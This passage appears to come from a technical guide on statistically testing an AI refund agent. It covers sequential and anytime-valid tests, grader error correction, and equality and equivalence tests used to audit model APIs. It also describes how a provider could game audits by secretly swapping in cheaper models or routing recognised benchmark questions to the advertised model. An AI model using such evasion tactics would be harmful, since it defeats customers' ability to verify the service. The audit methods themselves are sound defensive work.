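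Allowing some failures solves this problem but requires more runs. Legay and Delahaye describe a single sampling plan, which fixes a number of runs *n* and a limit *c* in advance. In the refund test, the agent passes if it makes at most *c* wrong payments. The clause requires α = 0.05 at a rate of 1%, and because it has four limits, each test has a β of 0.025 at a rate of 0.5%. With *c* = 0, α requires at least 299 runs, while β allows at most five. Raising *c* brings the two requirements closer together, and at *c* = 27 about 3,720 runs satisfy both.

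The shop needs that many runs for card payments and the same number for gift cards, 7,440 in total. Testing the limit on correct refunds would take only about 850 runs per group, so the rarer event determines the cost. Bhardwaj puts a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so the refund test would cost between $37,200 and $111,600. But his own 7,605 trials cost $227, about three cents each, and at that price the test would cost about $220.

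### Wald's sequential test

A fixed plan uses all its runs even when the answer is obvious early. In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the tester chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, here 0.5% and 2%. After every run, the tester compares how probable the results so far would be under each rate, and stops when the evidence for one over the other is strong enough.

A failure is four times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%, so it adds ln 4 = 1.386 to a running score. A clean run adds ln(0.98/0.995), which is −0.0152. With α as the wrong-acceptance risk and β as the wrong-rejection risk, the rule is

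$$\text{accept if the score} \le \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta},\qquad \text{reject if the score} \ge \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}.$$

For α = β = 0.05, these limits are −2.944 and 2.944. With no failures, the test accepts after 194 clean runs, since 2.944/0.0152 is just under 194. Each failure raises the number of clean runs needed by about 91. The test rejects if a third failure occurs within the first 82 runs or a fourth within the first 175.

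The conventions are worth checking before this test is implemented. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) gives the limits as log(β/(1 − α)) and log((1 − β)/α), because its α is the risk of wrong rejection. Legay and Delahaye's survey prints the two verdicts the wrong way round. The limits are also approximate. They keep the sum of the two actual risks within α + β, but one risk can slightly exceed its target, and here it reaches 5.3%.

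A fixed plan for the same rates and risks takes 523 runs and allows five failures. The sequential test takes an average of about 320 runs for an agent that fails 0.5% of the time and 210 for one that fails 2% of the time, according to Wald's approximation, which is slightly too low. The agent with the 0.5% rate passes after the minimum of 194 runs in 38% of tests. The sequential test has no maximum length, and it tends to run longest for an agent with a failure rate near 1.1%. The shop can cap the number of runs and send agents that reach the cap back for more work. This rejects more good agents but does not increase the risk of wrong acceptance. AgentAssay has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases.

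Neither risk limit applies to failure rates between 0.5% and 2%, which form the indifference region. An agent with a rate of 1% would pass this test about 58% of the time, so the test doesn't enforce the clause's bound of 1%. To enforce that bound, the unacceptable rate must be set to 1%. With the clause's risks, the test then accepts after 590 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 138 runs to that requirement. An agent with a rate of 0.5% needs about 1,800 runs on average, which is still about half of the fixed plan's 3,720.

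| Procedure | What it decides | Runs | Result for an agent at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding estimate | The rate to within 0.01, with 95% confidence | 18,445 | Interval reaches about 1.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson estimate | The same | At most 9,701 | Interval lies well below 1% |
| Zero-failure test | Whether the rate is below 1% | 299 | Rejected 78% of the time |
| Fixed plan, up to 5 failures | 0.5% against 2% | 523 | Rejected 5% of the time |
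| Wald's test | 0.5% against 2% | 194 if all are clean, about 320 on average | Rejected about 5% of the time |

AgentAssay reports that Wald's test reduced the number of trials by 78% in all three of its scenarios, though its introduction mentions a reduction of about 50%. In the refund example with rates of 0.5% and 2%, the reduction is roughly 40% for an agent with a true rate of 0.5%, 60% for one at 2% and 63% for one that never fails. The reduction depends on the agent's true rate and on the fixed plan used for comparison, so the shop should not plan on 78%.

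### Checking the results before the test ends

Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, Wald's limits account for the possibility of a decision after every run. Suppose the shop starts with the 299-run test and, after a failure, extends it until the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit falls below 1%. It would then accept an agent with no failures in 299 runs, one in 473, two in 628 or three in 773. Each of these is a valid test on its own, but an agent with a failure rate just over 1% has four chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 11%. Further extensions would raise this probability again.

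The same mistake is common in statistical software. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found that, of the ten that choose their own sample size when estimating probabilities, only two used a sound method. Several tools recompute an interval after every run and stop when it is narrow enough. The interval's width depends partly on the sample average, so the analyses that stop early are a biased selection.

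An anytime-valid test avoids this problem and lets the tester stop at any moment, for any reason. One way to build such a test is to bet against the hypothesis that the agent is unacceptable. The tester starts with €1 and bets on each run being clean, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 2%. After *n* runs, the tester has

$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda\,(0.02-X_i)\big),$$

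where λ sets the size of the bets. If the true rate is 2% or more, the tester cannot expect to make a profit, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever reaching €20 to 1/20. The shop can therefore accept the agent as soon as *W*ₙ reaches 20, with a wrong-acceptance risk of at most 5%. With λ = 0.765, a clean run multiplies the money by 0.995/0.98 and a failure divides it by four. These are Wald's ratios turned upside down. The test accepts after 198 clean runs, only four more than Wald's.

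Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, propose a certificate based on this idea and show that the best choice of bet gives Wald's test exactly. In their experiments, the rate of wrong certification was at most 0.0471 for every permitted bet. The certificate assumes only that, if the agent is unacceptable, the next run has at least the stated chance of failing whatever happened before, so runs need not be independent. Reaching €20 is evidence only against a failure rate of at least 2% on every run, so an agent that gets worse halfway through the test could still pass.

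Koning and van Meer show in *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) how to turn any valid test on a fixed number of observations into an anytime-valid test that gives the same result at the end. Suppose the budget for the 299-run test runs out after 200 runs without a failure. An agent with a failure rate of 1% would complete the remaining 99 runs without a failure with probability 0.37. The shop could accept the agent at random with that probability and keep the overall risk at 5%. Most shops would rather not accept an agent at random, but they can use 0.37 as the permitted risk in a later test.

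Other recent methods stop when an estimate becomes precise enough. *CELEUS* (2026) uses betting-style tests for model evaluations and stops when its interval is 0.05 wide. On every dataset, the interval missed the true value in fewer than 5% of experiments. According to the paper, this result covers only the stopping rule it tested and does not guarantee the numerical approximation. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian rule that relies on test items being in random order and on the model not changing during the test. If the shop ran all its card payments before its gift cards, such a rule could stop before the agent handled a gift card. A precise estimate can also leave acceptance undecided, since an interval from 0.8% to 1.2% is narrow but doesn't settle whether the rate is below 1%.

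### Repeated runs and related orders

The calculations so far assume that every run uses a newly drawn order. Suppose the shop instead picks ten orders and runs each 30 times. The agent that fails only on gift cards, which make up 1% of requests, passes if none of the ten orders involves one. This has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, even though the shop sees 300 clean runs. With 299 separate orders, the same agent would pass only 5% of the time. An anytime-valid test doesn't help, because once an order has succeeded, the agent is more likely to succeed on it again.

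*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites *τ-bench* results that show the same kind of clustering. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on about 25% of the tasks. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have done so on only about 2% of them. Khanal and colleagues also report systematic violations of independence in their own experiment, which ran 396 tasks three times with each of ten models.

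Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. If *n* tasks have success probabilities *x* and the tester runs each *K* times, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. Bjarnason and colleagues report that, in the configuration where DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points over ten passes through the same 500 coding tasks. If every pass had used new tasks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, the choice of tasks accounts for about half of the total variance. Ten passes through the same tasks would therefore reduce the standard error only from 2.1 to about 1.6 points,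 while a single pass through 5,000 different tasks would reduce it to 0.7.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting it for agent benchmarks and finds that the stability of results varies with task difficulty and model ability. *K* runs on each of *n* tasks are worth about *nK*/(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 coding runs are worth about 900.

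Results on different tasks can also be related. In Miller's data, models tended to pass or fail questions about the same text passage together. Accounting for this made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one reading test and 1.10 times as large on another. The first test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision it appeared to have. The shop faces the same problem if its sample contains many orders from one customer or one faulty batch. It can draw one order from each such group, or treat the group as the unit when it calculates the standard error. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does the latter for tables of evaluation results, using methods that its documentation describes as decades old.

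The shop has to repeat a particular order to learn whether it fails always or occasionally. But for a bound on the whole population of orders, a new order almost always provides more information than another run of an old one.

### Sampling from the operational profile

Khanal and colleagues take their definition of reliability from engineering, where it is the probability that a system works under stated conditions for a stated time. For the shop, those conditions are the operational profile. A test set with a different mix of tasks measures a different probability, however many runs it includes. Khanal and colleagues use equal numbers of tasks from three fields and four ranges of duration, which makes the groups easy to compare, but a real workload may have different proportions.

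The shop can oversample a rare group if it weights the results afterwards. Suppose half of its test orders involve gift cards, compared with 1% of real requests. The agent that fails only on gift cards then has an unweighted failure rate of 50%, which weighting corrects to 1%. Weighting cannot account for requests missing from the sample, such as those using a payment type the shop introduced in October.

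### Errors by the grader

A grader can raise false alarms as well as miss failures. If it detects a share *D* of real failures and raises a false alarm on a share *F* of correct runs, it reports failures at the rate

$$o=pD+(1-p)F.$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5%, and the grader detects 90% of wrong payments but wrongly flags 1% of correct runs. The reported rate is 0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 1.4%. The agent meets the 1% bound but appears to break it, and more than two thirds of its reported failures are false alarms. With this grader, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below about 9% and too low when it is above that.

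If *D* and *F* are known, one can solve for the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the correction, which Rogan and Gladen introduced for medical screening in 1978, as

$$\hat p=\frac{o-F}{D-F}.$$

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01445 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.005. The correction removes the bias but not the noise. The clause's test of 0.5% against 1% becomes a test of reported rates of 1.4% against 1.9%, which takes about 10,600 runs instead of 3,720.

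The shop also has to measure *D* and *F*, usually by comparing the grader's verdicts with a person's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the error of the corrected rate. For failures, their formula gives a variance of approximately

$$\frac{1}{(D-F)^2}\left(\frac{o(1-o)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2F(1-F)}{m_1}+\frac{p^2D(1-D)}{m_0}\right),$$

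where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of correct and failed runs that a person has labelled. Because failures are rare, the term for false alarms is usually the largest of the two labelling terms. For a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the shop would need about 12,400 labelled correct runs, even with unlimited test runs. A person who labelled about 5,000 test runs directly would achieve the same precision without any grader. When *D* and *F* are close together, the denominator is small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable.

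When failures are rare, it is better to have a person check every run the grader flags, which is about 54 of the 3,720 runs at the rates above. This removes the false alarms, so missed failures are the only grading errors left. If the grader detects 90% of failures, the shop can test the confirmed failures against a limit of 0.9% instead of 1%, which requires about 11% more runs. The model clause requires its grader to find 198 of 200 planted errors but does not cover false alarms, so the clause should include this check.

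Missed failures are more dangerous because nothing prompts a person to look at them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) measured a detection rate of about 0.2 for language-model graders of agents that handle real transactions. In one batch the grader reported no failures at all, and the paper argues that such a result can't bound the true failure rate without independent human labels. If the shop had established that its grader detects 20% of wrong payments, 299 clean verdicts would show only that the true rate of wrong payments is below about 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 1,500 clean verdicts. The paper's figure of 0.2 counts kinds of failure rather than individual cases, so the shop can't simply use it in this calculation. Planted errors are also likely to be easier to detect than natural ones unless the shop copies them from real incidents.

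### A simulation checked with MultiVeStA

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, applied statistical model checking to a simulation that contained a language model. They used MultiVeStA, a tool that runs an existing simulator until its estimates are precise enough. The simulation was adapted from Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. For one resident, a language model classified the neighbours from short messages such as "Sky is beautiful". All other residents followed the original rule.

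The study estimated the average share of happy residents at each of 60 steps, with 95% intervals at most 0.1 wide. Both versions needed 20 simulations. The original took about 2 seconds and the modified version took 8,917 seconds, because each of its simulations made 61 language-model calls of about 7.3 seconds each. Blando and colleagues found no difference between the two versions in statistical tests and conclude that the language model did not change the simulation's behaviour.

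The running time is a useful measurement, but the conclusion is weaker than it seems. With the study's settings, the language model's resident is one of about 320 on the grid. Even if the model misclassified everything and its resident was always unhappy, the share of happy residents would fall directly by only about 0.003. Effects on other residents could add to this, but an interval up to 0.1 wide could easily miss the difference.

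The 20 simulations also provide no firm guarantee. According to Budde and colleagues, MultiVeStA by default keeps recomputing an interval until it is narrow enough, and this method reaches its stated confidence only as the required width approaches zero. Hoeffding's bound would require 738 simulations for the same width, or nearly four days at the measured speed. The estimates from 20 simulations may still be accurate, since the share of happy residents varied little.

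Before the full simulation, the researchers tested four sizes of language model on four messages, in two roles, three times each. The two smaller models made mistakes or got stuck, while the two larger ones each passed all 24 checks. If the checks were independent random samples, 24 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 12%. But the checks used just eight different prompts at temperature 0, and if the repetitions added no information, the limit would be about 31%. The full simulation made 1,220 calls, so even a 1% error rate would produce about 12 wrong answers. Each neighbour's true group is available in the simulator, so a direct test could compare the language model's answers with it and apply a bound to the share of wrong ones.

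## Testing whether a replacement matches a reference agent

When the standard is another system, the shop must compare runs of the replacement with runs of the reference agent, both of which vary by chance, rather than test against a fixed number such as 1%. This happens whenever a supplier updates the model, the shop changes providers, an engineer installs a faster way of generating tokens, or the shop switches to a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and money.

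### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that two distributions are equal and rejects it if the samples differ more than chance would explain. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one measure of how much they differ. It uses a function *k*, called a kernel, that gives the similarity of two outputs, and compares similarity within each distribution with similarity between them:

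$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k(z,z')].$$

The subscripts show which distributions *z* and *z′* come from. Some papers use the name for the square root of this quantity.

For the refund agents, let *k* be 1 if two runs have the same label and 0 otherwise. Two runs of the reference agent have the same label with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. For two runs of the candidate, the probability is 0.86915, and for one run of each, it is 0.88675. The MMD is therefore 0.905 + 0.86915 − 2 × 0.88675 = 0.00065. With this kernel, the MMD always equals the sum of the squared differences between the label probabilities, here 0.02² + 0.015² + 0.005².

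A tester can check whether an estimated MMD is too large to be chance by shuffling the results between the two agents. Suppose four runs of the reference agent all end in correct refunds and four runs of a replacement all end in escalation. The estimate is 2, the largest possible value. If the agents were identical, every division of the eight results into two groups of four would be equally likely. There are 70 such divisions, and only two put all the refunds in one group and all the escalations in the other, so the probability of this result would be 2/70, or about 0.03. A test at the usual 0.05 level would reject the hypothesis that the agents are identical.

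For free text, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, prefer a kernel that counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token. A kernel that checks whether two outputs are identical would detect any difference with enough samples, but small samples of long text may contain no duplicates. The position-counting kernel can miss differences in how agents combine words. Suppose one agent writes "valid, pay" half the time and "suspicious, escalate" the other half, while another splits its outputs equally between "valid, escalate" and "suspicious, pay". Both agents use each word equally often at each position, so the MMD is 0, although they never produce the same output.

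### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues used this test to check whether commercial services run the models they advertise. In their simulations, each test used 25 prompts asking the model to continue short Wikipedia passages in five languages. Each system produced an average of ten completions per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The kernel compared only completions of the same prompt, so the test did not rely on overall frequencies alone.

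The test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, where power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. It had much less power against a copy that stored weights in 16 bits instead of 32. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of the tested swaps within the Llama family.

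In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a particular provider's service for one model, across nine providers and four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the weights Meta had published, and accepted it if it matched them at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 differed from both. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Its code and data are public.

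A rejection doesn't mean that the service is worse. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD between two systems explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences. Some pairs of systems had a large MMD but similar accuracy because both failed nearly every task, in different ways.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Later work found that text-based tests miss many substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to 8-bit copies and found that its power stayed below 20% for smaller models. Gao and colleagues' median power also covers cruder changes, such as 4-bit copies and watermarks, which may partly explain why it is higher. Cai and colleagues also tested mixtures of outputs from a larger model and its 8-bit copy. When only 20% of the outputs came from the copy, the test rejected equality hardly more often than it would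 for an honest provider.

Partial changes of this size do occur. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their peak, and that nobody detected them for weeks.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and audited 24 endpoints across three of them. A fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, matched 11 endpoints to a different model from the one advertised. The equality test rejected 11 of the 24 endpoints on competition mathematics and 16 on graduate-level science questions.

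Zhang and colleagues also found that a service can pass the equality test and still perform much worse on other questions. One service's version of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint and passed the equality test on mathematics and science questions, but its accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. In a controlled experiment with known substitutions, the equality test missed 18.67% of them, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a pass as proof of faithful service. The shop should therefore test a replacement on its own refund requests.

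Other auditors watch for changes over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them on models with public weights. None has been confirmed, because two of the providers they contacted did not reply and two declined to give details. The method needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter marketplace supplied them.

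The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the output text. It uses prompts on which two tokens tie as the most probable, so the model's answer varies even at temperature 0. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie and leaves one answer. Over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which an entirely different model replaced a Mistral model.

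Frequent testing creates false alarms. An hourly test at the 0.05 level would raise about 438 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. The 2025 study therefore reported a change only when its test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above that statistic's recent average. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes *Stability Monitor*, a service that compares each new fingerprint with a fixed baseline and combines the evidence over time. Such monitors can detect changes far too small to matter to a refund agent. The shop could use one as a cheap way to decide when to run a proper comparison.

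### Equivalence within a stated margin

An equality test limits how often an identical replacement is wrongly rejected, but not how often a worse one is wrongly accepted. With 100 runs of each agent, a test on correct refunds would miss a drop from 95% to 93% about nine times in ten, and a drop from 95% to 90% roughly 73% of the time. A supplier could therefore make a worse replacement more likely to pass by running each agent fewer times.

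An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the hypothesis that the agents differ by at least a stated margin Δ and accepts the replacement only if the data reject that hypothesis. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests, known as TOST. If *D* is the reference agent's probability of a correct refund minus the replacement's, the tests must reject both

$$D\le-\Delta\quad\text{and}\quad D\ge\Delta.$$

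With each test at the 0.05 level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for *D* to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ. The 0.05 level now limits α, the wrong-acceptance risk. The table uses the shop's tolerance of 0.02 as the margin.

| Runs of each agent | Correct refunds, reference and replacement | 90% interval for *D* | Equality test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 and 93 | −0.035 to 0.075 | No difference found | Not shown |
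| 3,000 | 2,850 and 2,835 | −0.004 to 0.014 | No difference found | Equivalent |
| 3,000 | 2,850 and 2,790 | 0.010 to 0.030 | Different | Not shown |
| 30,000 | 28,500 and 28,200 | 0.007 to 0.013 | Different | Equivalent |

In the last row, the agents are almost certainly different, but the difference is small enough for the shop to accept.

A tolerance in total variation distance covers every event, not just correct refunds. With three labels, the shop has to check only one difference per label, because the difference for any pair of labels is the same size as for the remaining label. As with the four limits in the model clause, it can use the full 0.05 for each check. With ten labels, it would have to check 511 differences. A margin of 0.02 is far too loose for wrong payments, so the shop still needs its separate bound θ of 0.01.

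If the replacement is identical to the reference agent, about 2,570 runs of each give it a 90% chance of passing. If the true distance is 0.01, the same chance takes about 8,900 runs of each. The candidate's distance is exactly 0.02, which equals the margin, so it passes at most 5% of the time however many runs the shop does. To have a good chance of accepting it, the shop would need a wider margin, such as 0.03, which would take about 9,600 runs of each agent. If the shop would welcome an improvement, it can drop the test that rules one out and keep only the test that rules out a decline.

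Running both agents on the same orders can reduce these sample sizes. If identical agents gave different labels on only 2% of orders, about 540 orders would be enough instead of 2,570. Pairing helps if certain orders always lead to escalation, because both agents will escalate the same ones, but it doesn't help if each agent escalates at random.

The shop must choose the margin before it sees the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of five percentage points for comparisons among eight models because five points is small compared with the gap of 30 to 48 points between those models and the next group. But a shop should base its margin on the consequences of errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that its data would have passed. It treats such margins as limits on the size of an effect, not as declarations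 of equivalence, and adds that they do not rule out a slow build-up of smaller changes.

A shop that wants to stop early can use the betting approach. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) combines the evidence against the two one-sided hypotheses by taking the smaller amount. The shop could place one series of bets against "at least 0.02 worse" and another against "at least 0.02 better", and accept the replacement once both had turned €1 into €20.

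### Why free text needs labels or features

The number of runs needed to compare two distributions grows with the number of outputs the tester distinguishes. With a million equally likely outputs, a tester would expect to draw more than a thousand samples before any output repeats. Until outputs repeat, samples from two identical distributions look much like samples from two distributions that share no outputs.

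Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, determined how the requirement grows for *n* possible outputs. To distinguish equal distributions from ones at least ε apart, a tester needs a number of samples proportional to

$$\max\left\{\frac{n^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{n^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right\}.$$

Their ε is twice the total variation distance, so the shop's 0.02 becomes 0.04. The values below leave out an unknown constant factor, so they show only how the requirement grows.

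| Distinguishable outputs | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 1,100 |
| 1,000 | About 20,000 |
| 1 million | About 730,000 |
| 2⁵⁰, or two plausible tokens at each of 50 positions | About 790 billion |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ sequences of 50 tokens. For that many outputs, the formula gives more than 10¹⁷⁰ samples. Lowering the risk of error adds relatively few samples. According to the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), cutting the risk from 5% to 0.01% increases the sample size's main term for large *n* by only about 45%.

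These results concern exact equality, and testing for equivalence within a margin is harder still. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) consider a tester who knows the reference distribution completely. With *n* possible outputs, testing for exact equality takes a number of samples proportional to √*n*, but this rises to *n*/log *n* if the tester must accept any distribution within half the rejection distance. For a million outputs, √*n* is 1,000 and *n*/log *n* is about 72,000. The second test needs more samples because the tester has to measure the total size of many small differences, and most outputs appear too rarely to measure individually.

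These requirements are for the worst case. Gao and colleagues succeeded with about 250 completions from each system because quantization and watermarking often change token frequencies at many positions. But passing a test on such a feature leaves all other differences untested, so the shop can establish equivalence only for the labels or features it has chosen, such as the three refund outcomes or the length of a reply.

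An auditor who has a copy of the reference model can choose a more informative feature. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses that copy to rank each output of the service among many outputs of the reference model. If the two models are the same, all ranks are equally likely. The test reduces each output to a single number, so different output distributions can still produce the same distribution of ranks.

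### Speculative decoding

Some replacements are proved, rather than tested, to match the reference. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), a small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. Let *q*(*y*) and *p*(*y*) be the probabilities that the draft and target models give to token *y*. The software accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a new token from the distribution proportional to max(0, *p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*)).

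The refund probabilities show why this works. Suppose each label is a single token, the candidate is the draft model, and the reference agent is the target. The software accepts every proposed correct refund, so the probability of proposing and accepting one is 0.93. It accepts a proposed escalation with probability 0.05/0.065, so the probability of proposing and accepting one is 0.05. It always rejects a wrong payment. The probability of a rejection is therefore 0.02, which is the total variation distance between the two agents. Only "correct refund" is more probable under the target than under the draft, so the software replaces every rejected proposal with a correct refund. The final probabilities of a correct refund, an escalation and a wrong payment are 0.95, 0.05 and 0, the same as the reference agent's.

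In general, the probability that the software outputs *y* is

$$\min\{p(y),q(y)\}+\max\{0,\,p(y)-q(y)\}=p(y).$$

Speculative decoding gives each token the same distribution as ordinary decoding would, given the tokens before it, so complete outputs also have the same distribution. A poor draft model slows decoding but does not make it less accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that speculative decoding is usually two to three times as fast as ordinary decoding.

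The proof treats *p*(*y*) as a fixed number, but on a real server it varies slightly. Other requests in the same batch affect rounding, as Thinking Machines showed, and successive requests may go to different types of hardware. Checking several tokens in one pass can also change the order of additions from the order used when generating them one at a time. Speculative decoding then preserves the probabilities the server computes during the check, which may differ slightly from those it would have computed without the check.

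Rounding probably has little effect on labels. If it changes each next-token distribution by at most 0.00001, the distribution of 1,000-token outputs changes by at most 0.01. The exact text is much more sensitive, especially at temperature 0, where rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers at temperature 0 and found that the outputs never exactly matched those of their own copies of the models.

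The shop can measure this background variation by comparing the reference agent with itself, for example at quiet and busy times. If an equality test rejects that comparison too, the shop can learn little from its result on a replacement. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check, in which auditors with a trusted copy of the model repeat the provider's computation with the same random seed and allow for small numerical differences. The proof for speculative decoding covers the algorithm but not the program that implements it, so it is still useful to compare labelled runs with the reference agent's.

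### Providers that profit from substitution

In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) note that a provider paid per token can increase its profit by secretly using a cheaper model. Customers may blame poor results on the randomness of the output. Cai and colleagues add that a provider could recognize common benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. The shop can make this harder by using test orders that look like ordinary requests.

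Saig and colleagues propose paying according to the result of a statistical test. The customer doesn't need to know the provider's exact costs, only an upper limit *b* on what the provider saves by using the cheaper model. For a test that pays when an output looks like the work of the better model, the payment is

$$B=\frac{b}{1-(\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN})},$$

where FP is the probability that the cheaper model earns the payment and FN is the probability that the better model misses it.

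Suppose the provider can save up to €0.01 per request by replacing the reference agent with the candidate, and the shop pays only for correct refunds. With FP = 0.93 and FN = 0.05, 1 − FP − FN is 0.02, so the payment is €0.01/0.02, or €0.50 per correct refund. At that rate, the provider earns €0.01 more per request on average by using the reference agent, which cancels the saving. For the best possible test, 1 − FP − FN equals the total variation distance between the two agents, so the payment rises as they become harder to distinguish.

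Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, in which the hardware attests to the model and software that are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using such an environment reduced throughput by less than 3%. The approach requires that the provider offer attestation and that the customer trust the chip manufacturer.

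## Checking a Markov model fitted to agent logs

Each test so far uses a sample of runs to answer one question. A team that keeps logs can instead fit a Markov chain to them and compute the answers to many questions from the chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a pipeline for this called TraceToChain. In one of its motivating cases, developers know their refund agent's success rate on *τ-bench* and want to find out how it would perform with a larger step limit or a fallback search tool, without rerunning the benchmark for each question.

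### From log entries to a chain

TraceToChain turns each log entry into a list of numbers that encode details such as the tool used, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. It then groups similar entries into clusters, which become the states of the chain. It starts with every entry in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. It chooses the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score, which is high when entries lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. Every finished run ends in one of two additional states, success or failure.

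Next, the software counts the transitions. If the logs contain *c*ᵢⱼ moves from state *i* to state *j*, *c*ᵢ moves out of state *i* in total, and *m* clusters, the estimated probability is

$$\hat Q_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}.$$

Adding 1 to every count, called Laplace smoothing, gives a small positive probability to transitions that never occurred in the logs. The same formula applies to moves into success and failure, so the denominator contains *m* + 2.

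The first check compares the fitted chain with a second-order chain, in which the next step depends on the last two states. The second-order chain always fits the logs at least as well, so the comparison uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra parameters. The second-order chain has the better AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1 for each parameter it adds. The second check is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of step counts in successful runs with the distribution the chain predicts. It rejects the chain if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is too big to be chance. If either check fails, the paper advises developers not to use the chain for reliability figures, and to split the logs, choose other features or try a richer model.

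An accepted chain yields probabilities through its fundamental matrix,

$$N=(I-Q)^{-1}=I+Q+Q^2+\cdots,$$

where *Q* contains the transitions among the working states. The entry *N*ᵢⱼ is the expected number of visits to state *j* in a run that starts in state *i*. If *r* lists the probabilities of moving directly to success from each state, and *e* picks out the starting state, the probabilities of success within *d* steps and of eventual success are

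$$R(d)=e^{\top}(I-Q^{d})\,N\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_\infty=e^{\top}N\,r.$$

### A three-state example

Suppose the shop has logs of 200 runs by the candidate, and the clusters correspond to three calls: look up the order, check it against the policy, and decide. Sometimes the check shows that the agent opened the wrong order, and the agent repeats the lookup. A run succeeds if it ends in a correct refund or an escalation, and fails if it ends in a wrong payment.

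| From | To look up | To check | To decide | To success | To wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
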